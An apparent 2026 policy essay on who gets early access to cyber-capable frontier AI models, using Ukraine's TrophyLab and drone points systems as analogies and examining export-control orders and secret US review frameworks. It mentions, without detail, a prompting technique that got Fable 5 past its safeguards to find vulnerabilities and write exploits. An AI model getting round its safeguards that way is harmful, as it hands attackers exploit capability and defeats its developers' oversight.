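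The rules are public. *TrophyLab*, from the American Chamber of Commerce in Ukraine, lists who may apply: Ukrainian state bodies, military units and defence companies, as well as the authorities of partner states and defence companies established in those states. Applicants fill in a questionnaire and usually get an answer within ten business days. *Over 130 Ukrainian companies applied for access to russian weapons data*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, adds that officials check every applicant for ties to Russia and for sanctions, and successful applicants sign an agreement.

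Users can then read the research or ask for a physical sample, which they may have to return or may destroy in testing. The platform's administrator reviews the request, and the agency that holds the sample must approve it. Users must send the platform a report within ten business days of finishing, and may lose access if they don't. Other users see the report only if its author agrees, so Ukraine's government learns more from the exchange than any single company does.

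By its own count, TrophyLab holds more than 115 samples and 225 completed studies. Chapple's *Trophylab* reported for Radio Free Europe on 15 October that 376 foreign companies and agencies had received access. Five days later, The Ukrainian Tribune's *Nearly 400 foreign companies apply for access to Ukraine's database* (2026) gave almost the same number for foreign applications, out of more than 650 in total. Either the ministry has approved nearly every foreign applicant, or one of the two reports has confused applications with approvals. All these figures measure activity but don't show how many countermeasures it has produced.

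### Training AI on footage that nobody can copy

On 12 March 2026, Fedorov announced that Ukrainian companies and allied countries could train AI models on Ukraine's combat footage. The collection holds millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of drone flights and grows daily. More than 9,000 Ukrainian drones are in the air, recording terabytes of video a day, according to Euromaidan Press's *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*.

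UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* explains that developers send their training code to a secure platform, which runs it on the data, so they never receive the footage. Elena Davlikanova writes for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, that each company gets data suited to its task while the full database stays with the government. For example, a company building a system to shoot down Shahed attack drones needs thousands of pictures of Shaheds but not pictures of trenches.

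Ukraine already uses such models itself. A tool called Vezha looks for Russian equipment in about 50,000 drone video streams. But developers told Euromaidan Press that battlefield data varies widely in quality, and that cleaning and labelling it takes more effort than collecting it. A large dataset therefore doesn't guarantee a useful model.

Ukraine has a second reason for keeping the footage. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, see the platform as a source of bargaining power. Partners could stop cooperating if they took the videos away, but as long as they need fresh data they have to stay on good terms with Kyiv, which can change or withdraw permission at any time.

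### How much did these arrangements help?

Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, says the points system encourages units to attack harder targets, including barracks and trucks more than 100 kilometres behind the front. In Business Insider's *Ukraine ‘E-Points’ System Steers Units Toward More Strategic Targets* (2026), she calls the system one of several reasons for Ukraine's recent momentum. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who now studies lessons from the fighting for a Ukrainian regiment, also says it has changed how soldiers choose targets.

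The ministry's totals are less informative. It counted 820,000 targets hit and 240,000 Russians killed in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Defense Ministry rewards bonuses to drone units based on battlefield results* (2026). Units would have attacked most of those targets without points and had a strong reason to report every hit. Comparing units that joined early with those that joined late would give a better measure of the points' effect, but the published figures are totals.

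Lehrer went further and credited openness and clear rules with stopping a much larger power "in its tracks". NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills* cites an estimate by *The Economist* that Ukraine retook nearly 189 square kilometres in 30 days, which is less than 0.2% of the land Russia occupied. Analysts at the Black Bird Group in Finland found that the Russian offensive had clearly lost momentum, though Russian troops were still gaining ground in some places.

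The change has many other explanations. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) attributes Russia's high losses partly to its habit of sending masses of troops against Ukrainian positions. Ukraine also had new types of drone and better planning. The United States kept sharing intelligence and let European countries pay for American weapons, as the Strategic Studies Institute's *Ukraine's War Effort in Mid-2026* (2026) notes.

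Lehrer's policy argument can hold without the military claim, because he only needs to show that the arrangements equipped Ukraine's forces better than central supply alone would have. The shorter delivery times are fair evidence of that, even though the ministry reported most of them itself. But a drone has to be built and driven to the front, while a company can switch on access to an AI model in seconds. Delays in AI access come from deciding who may have it, so TrophyLab's ten business days are the more useful comparison.

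### Would spreading AI widely work the same way?

Ukraine gives drones to its own soldiers, and hardly any of them will use a drone against Ukraine, so q in the inequality above is close to zero. By contrast, a model on general sale also reaches criminals and foreign intelligence services. Ukraine does limit outsiders' access to its drones, and President Zelensky has clamped down on exports that lack government approval.

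A defender of Lehrer's argument could answer that Russia already has plenty of drones. Michael Kofman, a military analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, said the two sides' drone capabilities were at "relative parity at the tactical level". When the enemy has the same tools, withholding them from one's own side achieves nothing. By that reasoning, the analogy was weak in July and became stronger once Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly caught up with Claude Mythos 5 at attacking networks. It remains weak for newer models that attackers can't yet match.

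The points system also spreads drones less evenly than Lehrer suggests. He complained that the American system concentrates the best tools among organisations that are already the best equipped, but Ukrainian soldiers make the same complaint about ePoints. Denys N., a drone pilot, told Shevko that a unit needs drones to earn drones, so one without the starting equipment never catches up, as in football's Premier League. In one month for which Petrov gives figures, two of the more than 400 units earned about 18% of all points, though differences in unit size may explain part of the gap.

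Central supply reduces the problem, since a unit with no points still gets drones. The ministry also uses the rankings to find weak units and help them improve. An AI developer that rewarded its most productive users would need a similar way to support the others. The first lesson therefore applies to defenders who have passed a check, and to everyone once attackers have an equally capable model. It does not show that a developer should immediately release a new capability to the public.

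### Does wide access remove the single point of failure?

Ukraine's drone makers are spread across the country, so no single Russian strike could stop production. This is a good argument for having many suppliers, but having many users doesn't provide the same protection. In June, for example, every user of Fable 5 lost access to it on the same day.

An AI equivalent of Ukraine's 300 manufacturers would be several models from different companies, including some that organisations can run on their own computers. A hospital or water company could then switch models if one supplier failed or a government cut off access. Open weights offer the most protection because nobody can revoke access to a downloaded model, but that also means nobody can cut off an attacker.

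Ukraine has also kept some central points. Units report their results through Delta, and DOT-Chain Defence processes their orders. Steckler and Winter-Levy count it as an advantage that the data centre inside the ministry gives Kyiv "a single point of control". The second lesson is still a reason to use several suppliers, but it doesn't help decide how many people each supplier should serve.

### Can rules replace favour?

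TrophyLab supports Lehrer's third lesson well, because a company can find out who qualifies and how long a decision should take. Users are vetted and their access can be revoked, so the closest equivalent in AI is vetted access. As Lehrer himself said, this doesn't support the case for open weights.

TrophyLab shares the weaknesses of the enemy's weapons, whereas a model that finds software flaws exposes weaknesses in systems that defenders themselves depend on. If TrophyLab's catalogue leaked, Russia would learn which weaknesses Ukraine had found and could repair some of them, but it would gain no new means of attack. A leak in the second case could do much more damage. TrophyLab's nearest counterpart in computer security is the sharing of information about attackers and their methods. The United States already has centres for this in each major industry, and Lehrer's lesson applies to them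 with little change.

The battlefield-data platform fits his account less well. The ministry decides what each partner gets and uses access to strengthen ties with allies, so it has wide scope to favour some partners over others. The beneficiaries include firms that were already powerful, such as the American data company Palantir. The Insider describes Ukraine as effectively the largest testing ground for Palantir's military AI. Still, the platform shows that many outsiders can work with sensitive material without taking it away. AI developers rely on the same principle when they let customers use a model but keep the weights.

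The points system is also less public than Lehrer says. He called it "public, legible, the same for every unit". The Washington Post reports that the values for each type of target are classified, although officials have published several. Units have to know roughly what a target is worth for the rewards to influence them, but outsiders can see only part of the system. This compromise may also be reasonable for AI, because publishing exactly what triggers a restriction could help people avoid it. Applicants would still need to know how to qualify.

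A clear rule also causes problems, because people aim at whatever it rewards. When hitting vehicles earned far more than hitting infantry, some drone crews chased vehicles and ignored Russian soldiers who were getting dangerously close. Shevko also reports that some units withheld intelligence from neighbouring units. A soldier told the BBC that units wasted time claiming each other's hits and struck vehicles that others had already disabled.

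Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, blames this on selfish officers, who he says are a minority. Another commander says in the press report *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* that his unit puts the task before the points and sometimes attacks low-value targets because the battle requires it. Officials raised the points for hitting infantry and began rewarding reconnaissance. Soldiers could argue for those changes because they knew what the system rewarded.

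An AI developer would face the same problem if it gave more access to whoever reported the most flaws. It would probably get many duplicate and trivial reports, and open-source maintainers already get too many of those. Rewarding repairs that users have installed would be closer to the real aim, but these would be harder to verify than a tank's destruction on video.

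## Who is left out, and what does waiting cost them?

Large foreign banks, makers of industrial equipment and open-source maintainers probably lost the most by waiting for Mythos Preview. They had code of their own to search, and many of them waited eight weeks or more. Small banks and hospitals probably lost less, because they mostly run software that other firms write and repair, and few of them employ anyone who could use such a model. Nobody has measured the harm, so most of the evidence consists of complaints.

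### Small banks, hospitals and utilities

Community bankers worried about protecting themselves while large banks had early access to Mythos, according to American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*. Their trade association, the Independent Community Bankers of America, took these concerns to Glasswing members, the Treasury and the White House in April.

In May ICBA and nine other trade associations sent the government twelve recommendations, published in the American Fintech Council's *Joint Trade Association Letter on AI-Driven Cybersecurity Risk* (2026). They asked for a national assessment of the risks, investment in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and simpler rules for reporting break-ins. They also wanted developers, agencies and infrastructure operators to test advanced models together. They did not ask for access to Mythos for their members,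 and seem to have wanted help with security more than the model.

Executive Order 14409 then directed agencies to help community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models. On 12 June, ICBA (2026) said it hoped this would lead to equitable access to federal resources.

In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*, Sha Edathumparampil, a technology chief at Baptist Health South Florida, pointed out that healthcare seemed to be missing from the list of Glasswing partners. He wanted AI developers to include both hospitals and the companies that write their software.

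HealthTech's *AI in Rural and Critical Access Healthcare* (2026) explains that many small rural hospitals lack the infrastructure and specialists of larger health systems. In a discussion published by the American Hospital Association (2026), a Microsoft manager who works with hospitals recalled that one hospital did not know how to start overseeing AI.

Firms that make operational technology, the systems that run pumps, power equipment and factory machines, were annoyed at being left out too, four people familiar with private discussions told Nextgov/FCW (*Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout*, 2026). American Water, one of the largest US water utilities, raised Mythos with the office of the National Cyber Director. These firms had reason to hurry because hackers backed by Iran had recently disrupted control systems in several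 industries, targeting equipment made by Rockwell Automation.

Health-ISAC, a non-profit through which health organisations share information about threats, was nevertheless wary of wide access. It feared that Mythos would endanger hospitals if it spread like Cobalt Strike, a tool for simulating cyberattacks. Criminals have abused Cobalt Strike since 2012, and Health-ISAC, Microsoft and the tool's owner made little progress against them until 2023, according to TechTarget.

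### Foreign governments had to persuade Washington too

Joachim Nagel, president of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, said in April that all relevant institutions should have access to Anthropic's Mythos "to avoid competitive distortions" (The Star, *Mythos access must be granted on level playing field, Nagel says*, 2026). The Bundesbank's chief supervisor, Michael Theurer, wanted European governments to demand access from Anthropic or the Trump administration (it-daily, *Bundesbank pushes EU to demand access to Anthropic’s Mythos*).

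*Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that by 11 May the European Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times and still had no access to the model. The US government opposed wider sharing at the time on security grounds. OpenAI was offering its own cybersecurity model to the Commission and to European governments and businesses.

Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that Anthropic may have wanted only the best outside testers, to keep the risk of a leak low. Britain's AISI had a proven record, whereas the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity". This would justify leaving out an inexperienced regulator, but it is a weaker reason to leave out a large bank with a strong security team.

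Japan got access to the AI model Mythos through the US Treasury. On 13 May Toru Nakashima, president of the banking group Sumitomo Mitsui, said the group was doing its best to look for weaknesses without Mythos, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). On 2 June Satsuki Katayama, the finance minister, announced that the Japanese government and some financial institutions had access. In the Financial Services Agency's record of her remarks, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), she credits a promise from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about three weeks earlier.

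She would not name the institutions, but said "it does not mean all financial institutions". She also said outside specialists would do much of the testing, because only companies such as Microsoft or Apple could do it all themselves. A bank's access is therefore of little use unless the firms that built its systems can take part.

India spent nearly two months in talks with the US administration before officials said Indian organisations were in the June expansion of access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors*. Gupta (2026) reports in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* that US restrictions on the next model, Mythos 5, then led India's IT ministry to build its own capacity for testing critical software instead of waiting.

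Japan and India are large enough to get meetings in Washington. A small country with equally vulnerable banks may have no comparable way to seek access, and nobody had published criteria for applying.

### What a late start costs in security

An organisation without the model could not search its own systems with the best tool available. The length of the wait varied a great deal:

| Who | When they could first use a model of the Mythos class | Wait from 7 April 2026 |
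|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing partners | 7 April | None |
| About 150 more organisations, including some in Japan | 2 June | 8 weeks |
| Any customer | 9 June, as Fable 5, which blocks most searches for flaws | 9 weeks |
| Other security teams that pass Anthropic's checks | 6 October | 26 weeks |

A security team that had to wait until October got no head start, because Anthropic's researchers had declared a week earlier that the head start was over.

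But such a team lost only the difference between Mythos and the next-best model it could use, which in 2026 was often modest. Katayama said that Japan already had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and that work with it was under way. GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's simulated attack only half as often as Mythos Preview. A model half as reliable can still find many flaws if its user runs it repeatedly, although it may miss the hardest ones.

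None of the complaints includes a count of flaws that stayed open or an example of a break-in that access would have prevented. Open-source maintainers come closest to a measurable loss, because Anthropic was holding thousands of confirmed flaws it had not yet reported to them. A maintainer with the model could have found such flaws without waiting for a report. But maintainers were already falling behind on the reports they had, so for many of them more findings would only have added to the backlog.

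### Does early access give a commercial lead?

Early access to Mythos probably gave banks little direct commercial advantage, because partners had to use it for defensive security. But CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell defensive security, so they could improve their services with a model that competing start-ups could not use, and could tell customers they had it. The early partners for GPT-5.6 presumably gained a broader lead, since a company can use a general model for almost any work, though they had exclusive access for only some weeks.

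Companies behave as if early access were valuable. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* says membership of the trusted-partner programme may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and that outsiders do not know how it works. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, who liked much of the executive order, told American Banker that voluntary review could become gatekeeping that favours established firms.

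Start-ups that build products on another company's model may also have to compete with that company. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* points out that Anthropic sells start-ups access to Claude while also selling its own coding and office products. When Anthropic holds a model back, its own programmers can use it long before a start-up's can. The conflict of interest predates the restrictions, but they add a security reason for delay that start-ups cannot check.

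None of these sources measures the advantage. A researcher could estimate it by comparing the contracts that security companies inside and outside Glasswing won after April, adjusting for the insiders already being larger and growing.

Early access may also affect what people are willing to say about a model. A tester who hopes to get the next model early has a reason to soften criticism of the current one. Glasswing partners initially had confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic later relaxed to let them share findings outside the programme. Anthropic said the partners had asked for confidentiality, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Anthropic allows Mythos users to share cyber threats*. Such agreements can delay warnings to outsiders even when everyone means well.

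It is plausible that reviewers hold back criticism for fear of losing access, but this is undocumented, and one case points the other way. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, found the way around Fable 5's safeguards that led to the model's withdrawal. But Anthropic sells its models through Amazon's cloud service, among others, so Amazon had little reason to fear losing access. A university laboratory would have more to lose. Researchers outside the programme, such as Khlaaf, can criticise freely but cannot test the model.

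### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check nationality in real time.

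Checking passports when customers signed up would have solved only part of the problem. An account often belongs to a company whose employees may all use it. Many companies also connect Fable to their own programs, which pass on requests from staff or customers whom Anthropic never sees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in its guide for affected businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, that even this indirect use by a foreign employee could count as an export.

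Mixed teams make a nationality rule hard to obey. Suppose one engineer in ten is a foreign national and each team has 20 engineers. If engineers are assigned to teams at random, only about 12% of teams (0.9^20) have no foreign member. The other 88% would have to split their work or stop using the model. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* suggests that global firms might end up using citizenship instead of role to decide which tools their staff may use.

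More than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Google, Adobe and Zoom, wrote to the government that weekend. They complained that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The order did take away Mythos 5, but Anthropic said it did not affect its other models, so partners should still have had Mythos Preview.

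Greenberg Traurig advised businesses that had built on Fable 5 to find every program that used the model, including any set to switch to the newest version automatically, and turn each one off or send its requests to another model. At the same time, the businesses had to check whether the replacement met their own policies, their promises to customers and the rules of their industry. In a bank or a hospital, that review could take longer than changing the software.

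The order probably did little direct harm to most customers. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few could have come to rely on it, and they could return to Claude Opus 4.8, which most had presumably been using the week before. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that British hospitals had been piloting Fable 5, but a pilot in its first days is easy to pause. The same order would have done far more damage if customers had been using the model for a year. None of the companies that complained published an estimate of its losses.

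Some users waited longer than others to regain access, and some returned to a more restricted model. By 30 June a set of US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, while Anthropic was still negotiating on behalf of its other partners, including those abroad. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Within days, some users also complained that the model had become worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

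The longer-lasting harm was to customers' trust. Alex Stamos, security chief of the software company Corridor, said American companies were rushing to sign back-up contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI* reports that foreign banks also began to spread their business among more AI suppliers because they feared another sudden withdrawal.

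France cited the episode when it announced that it would replace the American data company Palantir with a domestic supplier. France may have wanted to switch anyway, but its decision shows how withdrawing one company's product can lose another company business. The move to open-weight models also undermines the purpose of restriction, since no government can recall these models.

### One patch on its way to a small hospital

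Defenders of restriction reply that a small organisation doesn't need Mythos, because it benefits when a supplier that has the model repairs the software the organisation uses. To see how far this holds, suppose a Glasswing partner makes the database program that a rural hospital's patient-records system runs on.

1. The partner finds a serious flaw with Mythos and writes a patch. The hospital contributes nothing and needs no access.
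2. The partner publishes the patch. Attackers can now study it, and with a capable model may have a working exploit within the hour.
3. The company that makes the records system checks that it still works with the patched database. Edathumparampil says that such clinical systems have long upgrade cycles because hospitals need them running all the time.
4. The hospital's IT staff choose a time when doctors and nurses can manage without the system, then install the patch.
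5. An old scanner contains a version of the database that nobody maintains any more. The staff can only disconnect it or separate it from the rest of the network.

If the records company needs two weeks for its checks and the hospital installs updates once a month (both invented figures), the flaw stays open for an average of 29 days after the patch appears. Access to Mythos would shorten neither delay. Larger health systems are trying to move faster. Jefferson Health in Philadelphia wants to be able to install patches the same day, and the technology chief of University Hospitals in Cleveland thinks updates may become nightly. A hospital with two or three IT staff would struggle to do either.

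Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, told Nextgov/FCW that access alone fixes nothing, because an organisation still has to decide where to start. Jason Elrod, security chief of MultiCare Health System, said of the newest AI tools, "I don't have the money. I don't have the resources" (Digital Health Insights, *What could Claude Mythos mean for healthcare cyber risks?*, 2026). A small hospital may get more from Gold Eagle than from access to these tools. The White House launched this clearinghouse in July to send organisations practical information on repairs (Consumer Finance Monitor, *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*, 2026).

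The people left out are right that a supplier's patch covers only the supplier's code. It does nothing for the old scanner, the links the hospital has built between its systems, or careless settings like the one that let attackers into Change Healthcare, a payments company, in 2024.

The reply also depends on the right supplier having access. In April the maker of the database might have been a Glasswing partner, but the maker of the records system probably was not, and makers of industrial controls were asking for access. Leaving out a company that supplies hundreds of hospitals does far more harm than leaving out one hospital. Community banks depend on suppliers too. Many get their AI through the firms that run their core systems and, as ICBA told the Financial Stability Board, may have no say in which model those firms use.

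Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added on 2 June, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic Mythos access to grow four-fold to about 200 Glasswing partners*. So a hospital could not tell from the announcement whether the company that provides its patient records system was one of them.

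## Who decides who gets access, and can anyone check?

Since June 2026, AI developers and the US government have together decided who may use some of the strongest American models first, and outsiders can check very little about these decisions. The government has not published its criteria, the names of the organisations it has cleared or the framework for the process. Before officials became involved, the developers chose partners by their own unpublished criteria. Most critics accept that some technical details should stay secret, but they object to the hidden procedure because people who can't see it can't tell a sound decision from a favour.

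### What Executive Order 14409 says

The order describes a voluntary process. A developer with a powerful new model would go through it roughly as follows:

1. The developer asks the government whether the model counts as a covered frontier model.
2. Agencies measure the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether it passes the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency.
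3. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model. Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply to the government's use.
4. The developer and the government choose the other trusted partners together.

The text in the Federal Register says early access should promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. It sets no criteria for choosing partners, requires no explanation for a refusal and provides no way to appeal. Agencies share their test results with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn why its model crossed the threshold.

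The order's promise to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities is also loose. It extends to covered frontier models only "where appropriate", and the order expressly creates no right enforceable in court, so a hospital that gets nothing has no claim under it.

The order adds that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit. This does not rule out ever requiring one, because the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers, including export controls, unchanged. According to Just Security, an online law journal, the president would have needed a statute to create a permit system, and courts would quickly have blocked an attempt without one.

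*A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* argues that incentives can coerce developers into taking part even though the process is voluntary. The government helps choose who gets a model early, so taking part becomes a competitive advantage. The benchmark is also secret, so a developer has to ask to find out whether its model is covered. The article also considers that developers might ignore the framework because nothing forces them to use it, but ten days after Trump signed the order, the government gave them a strong reason to use it.

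### The export-control directive of 12 June

The Commerce Department's letter barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). But Just Security noted at the time that the government had not published the letter, its reasons or its legal basis. The publicly known reason is a jailbreak. *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that the administration had learned of a prompting technique that would let Fable 5 find vulnerabilities and write exploits. Anthropic replied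 that the technique was narrow and that other models already in use could produce the same results.

The order took little away from attackers if Anthropic was right, but if Anthropic was wrong, hundreds of millions of people had access to a model with a serious weakness in its safeguards. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy site, blamed the lack of any trusted, standard process for testing such a claim and choosing a proportionate response.

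The legal basis is uncertain too. The government cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its rules on "deemed exports", under which revealing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. Those rules fit an engineer showing a foreign colleague a secret design better than someone typing a question into a model, because the model's user receives an answer while the software stays on American servers. The Harvard Law Review doubted that such use was an export. It also noted that the letter required a licence for the two models themselves, not for particular answers, and asked whether Commerce could have added the models to its list of controlled items instead.

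Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, was more willing to accept the government's position. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he called the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. He was more concerned, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), that the United States has great power over frontier AI and no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it.

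Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute allowed the directive. It cited, among other things, an exemption for informational materials in the law on presidential emergency powers. That exemption would help Legion less if a court accepted the 2018 export act as the legal basis for the directive. The court may never decide whether the directive was lawful, because Commerce lifted the controls a week after the suit. However, judges sometimes decide such cases when a short-lived action is likely to happen again.

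Export control is also unusually hard to challenge in court, because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the ordinary review of agency actions. Challengers can still argue that an agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but they can't win merely by showing that it acted unreasonably. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a writer who had supported earlier attempts at AI oversight, called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

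On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Agencies had designated them as trusted partners, but neither their names nor the selection criteria became public, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the non-profit Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit over the government's secrecy. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted all export controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day in its more restricted form.

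The directive lasted 18 days. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and said it undercut safety and governance worldwide.

### GPT-5.6 and the question of who chose its users

With GPT-5.6, the government got a similar result without issuing a public order. OpenAI showed officials the model and its launch plans in advance. At their request, it began the launch with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That phrase could mean that OpenAI told officials whom it had chosen, or that it asked them to approve its choices.

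Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited preview "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. RANE (2026), the company that owns Stratfor, reported that OpenAI also said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, the administration gave OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

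On 17 July CNBC reported that the White House was now deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report and the official reply that participation was voluntary. Other accounts of the report described government control as a future possibility. Quartz (2026) wrote that Gold Eagle, the new clearinghouse for software flaws, would give a central government body the authority to choose partners, and Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* said future launches could require explicit approval.

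The White House's reply and CNBC's report can both be true, since a company may join a scheme voluntarily and then find that officials decide whom it may serve. The government provided better evidence in October, when it listed 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners it had cleared for early access. The earliest was dated 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview and almost three weeks before Gold Eagle began. Officials were therefore clearing recipients by then, whatever role the clearinghouse came to play. The messages do not show that officials also approve general releases. The main evidence for that is the reported approval of GPT-5.6.

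### The seven-page framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they met the deadline. On 3 August an unnamed White House official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies discussed it at the White House. The companies agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026), but the public and much of the industry could not see which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

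Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing, collects press reports of leaked details about the framework. According to these reports, it applies only to closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the 30-day review. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with a log of every user, and even the developer's employees would have limited access.

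The framework reportedly leaves out open models. That makes things easier for small developers who publish their weights, but it also means the government doesn't review the models that nobody can withdraw after release. The government would have had little power over the leading Chinese open models anyway.

Members of Congress, advocacy groups and a non-profit tried to find out more. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to provide, within 30 days, an unclassified explanation of the standards behind its restrictions, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump in a letter to publish the framework. They accept that the government may need to withhold some parts, but say it must disclose the standards, requirements, structure and workings (Americans for Responsible Innovation and others, 2026). The signatories included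 the R Street Institute and ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, and the group sued on 1 September. The government released 132 pages in mid-September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, stressed that the framework had been revealed only "very partly".

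The group then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government, but on 30 October the administration declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of what it was holding back:

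| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats; privilege for internal advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Privilege for internal advice |
| 28 messages to developers naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

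The national-security ground is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified, because that FOIA exemption protects only properly classified information. The government can sometimes classify a document after someone requests it, but it would have to explain how publication could do grave damage when several companies already know the contents. The privilege for internal advice mostly protects drafts and discussions, and courts have been reluctant to let agencies use it to hide rules they apply. The government has a stronger case for withholding the partners' names, because it says they come from confidential customer lists that developers submitted.

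The draft order is informative even to someone who hasn't read it, because the government offered it as the record covering the legal authority for both the framework and Gold Eagle. It dates from nine days before Trump signed the final version and includes a discussion of authorities with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The index lists no separate legal opinion, though one may exist.

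No court had ruled on the exemptions by 6 November. A judge can read the disputed pages in private before deciding, so someone outside the administration could check the government's reasons without making the framework public.

### Favouritism, retaliation and the advantage of size

In the Center for American Progress article, Adam Conner writes that secret selection would allow the administration to name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, for example, and leave out the Democratic National Committee. One party would then have a more capable model for its campaign, and the other might never find out. Conner offers no evidence that this has happened, but he argues that the public would have no way of knowing if it did.

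He also imagines a president who blocks one company's model but approves a competitor's in which the president's family has invested. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, has a related worry from the other side of politics. If a company can't earn anything from a model until officials approve it, those officials can demand concessions. They could start with demands about safety and go on to make demands about what the model may say.

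The main suspected target of retaliation is Anthropic. Since February the company had been fighting the Department of Defense, which wanted to use its models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic objected to fully automated killing and domestic mass surveillance, and the department tried to label it a "supply chain risk". The day after the June directive, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused the company of recklessly releasing Fable 5, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026).

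There are good reasons to doubt that revenge was the main motive. Amazon's researchers had found a real way around the safeguards, and officials soon asked OpenAI, which had a defence contract, to limit its own model. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought the episode looked like a disputed safety measure carried out with the wrong legal tool. Even Conner says another administration might legitimately have done the same. Anthropic got a 90-minute order and OpenAI only a request, but Fable 5 was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not. Publishing the administration's reasons could settle much of this, so secrecy hurts the administration too if it acted in good faith.

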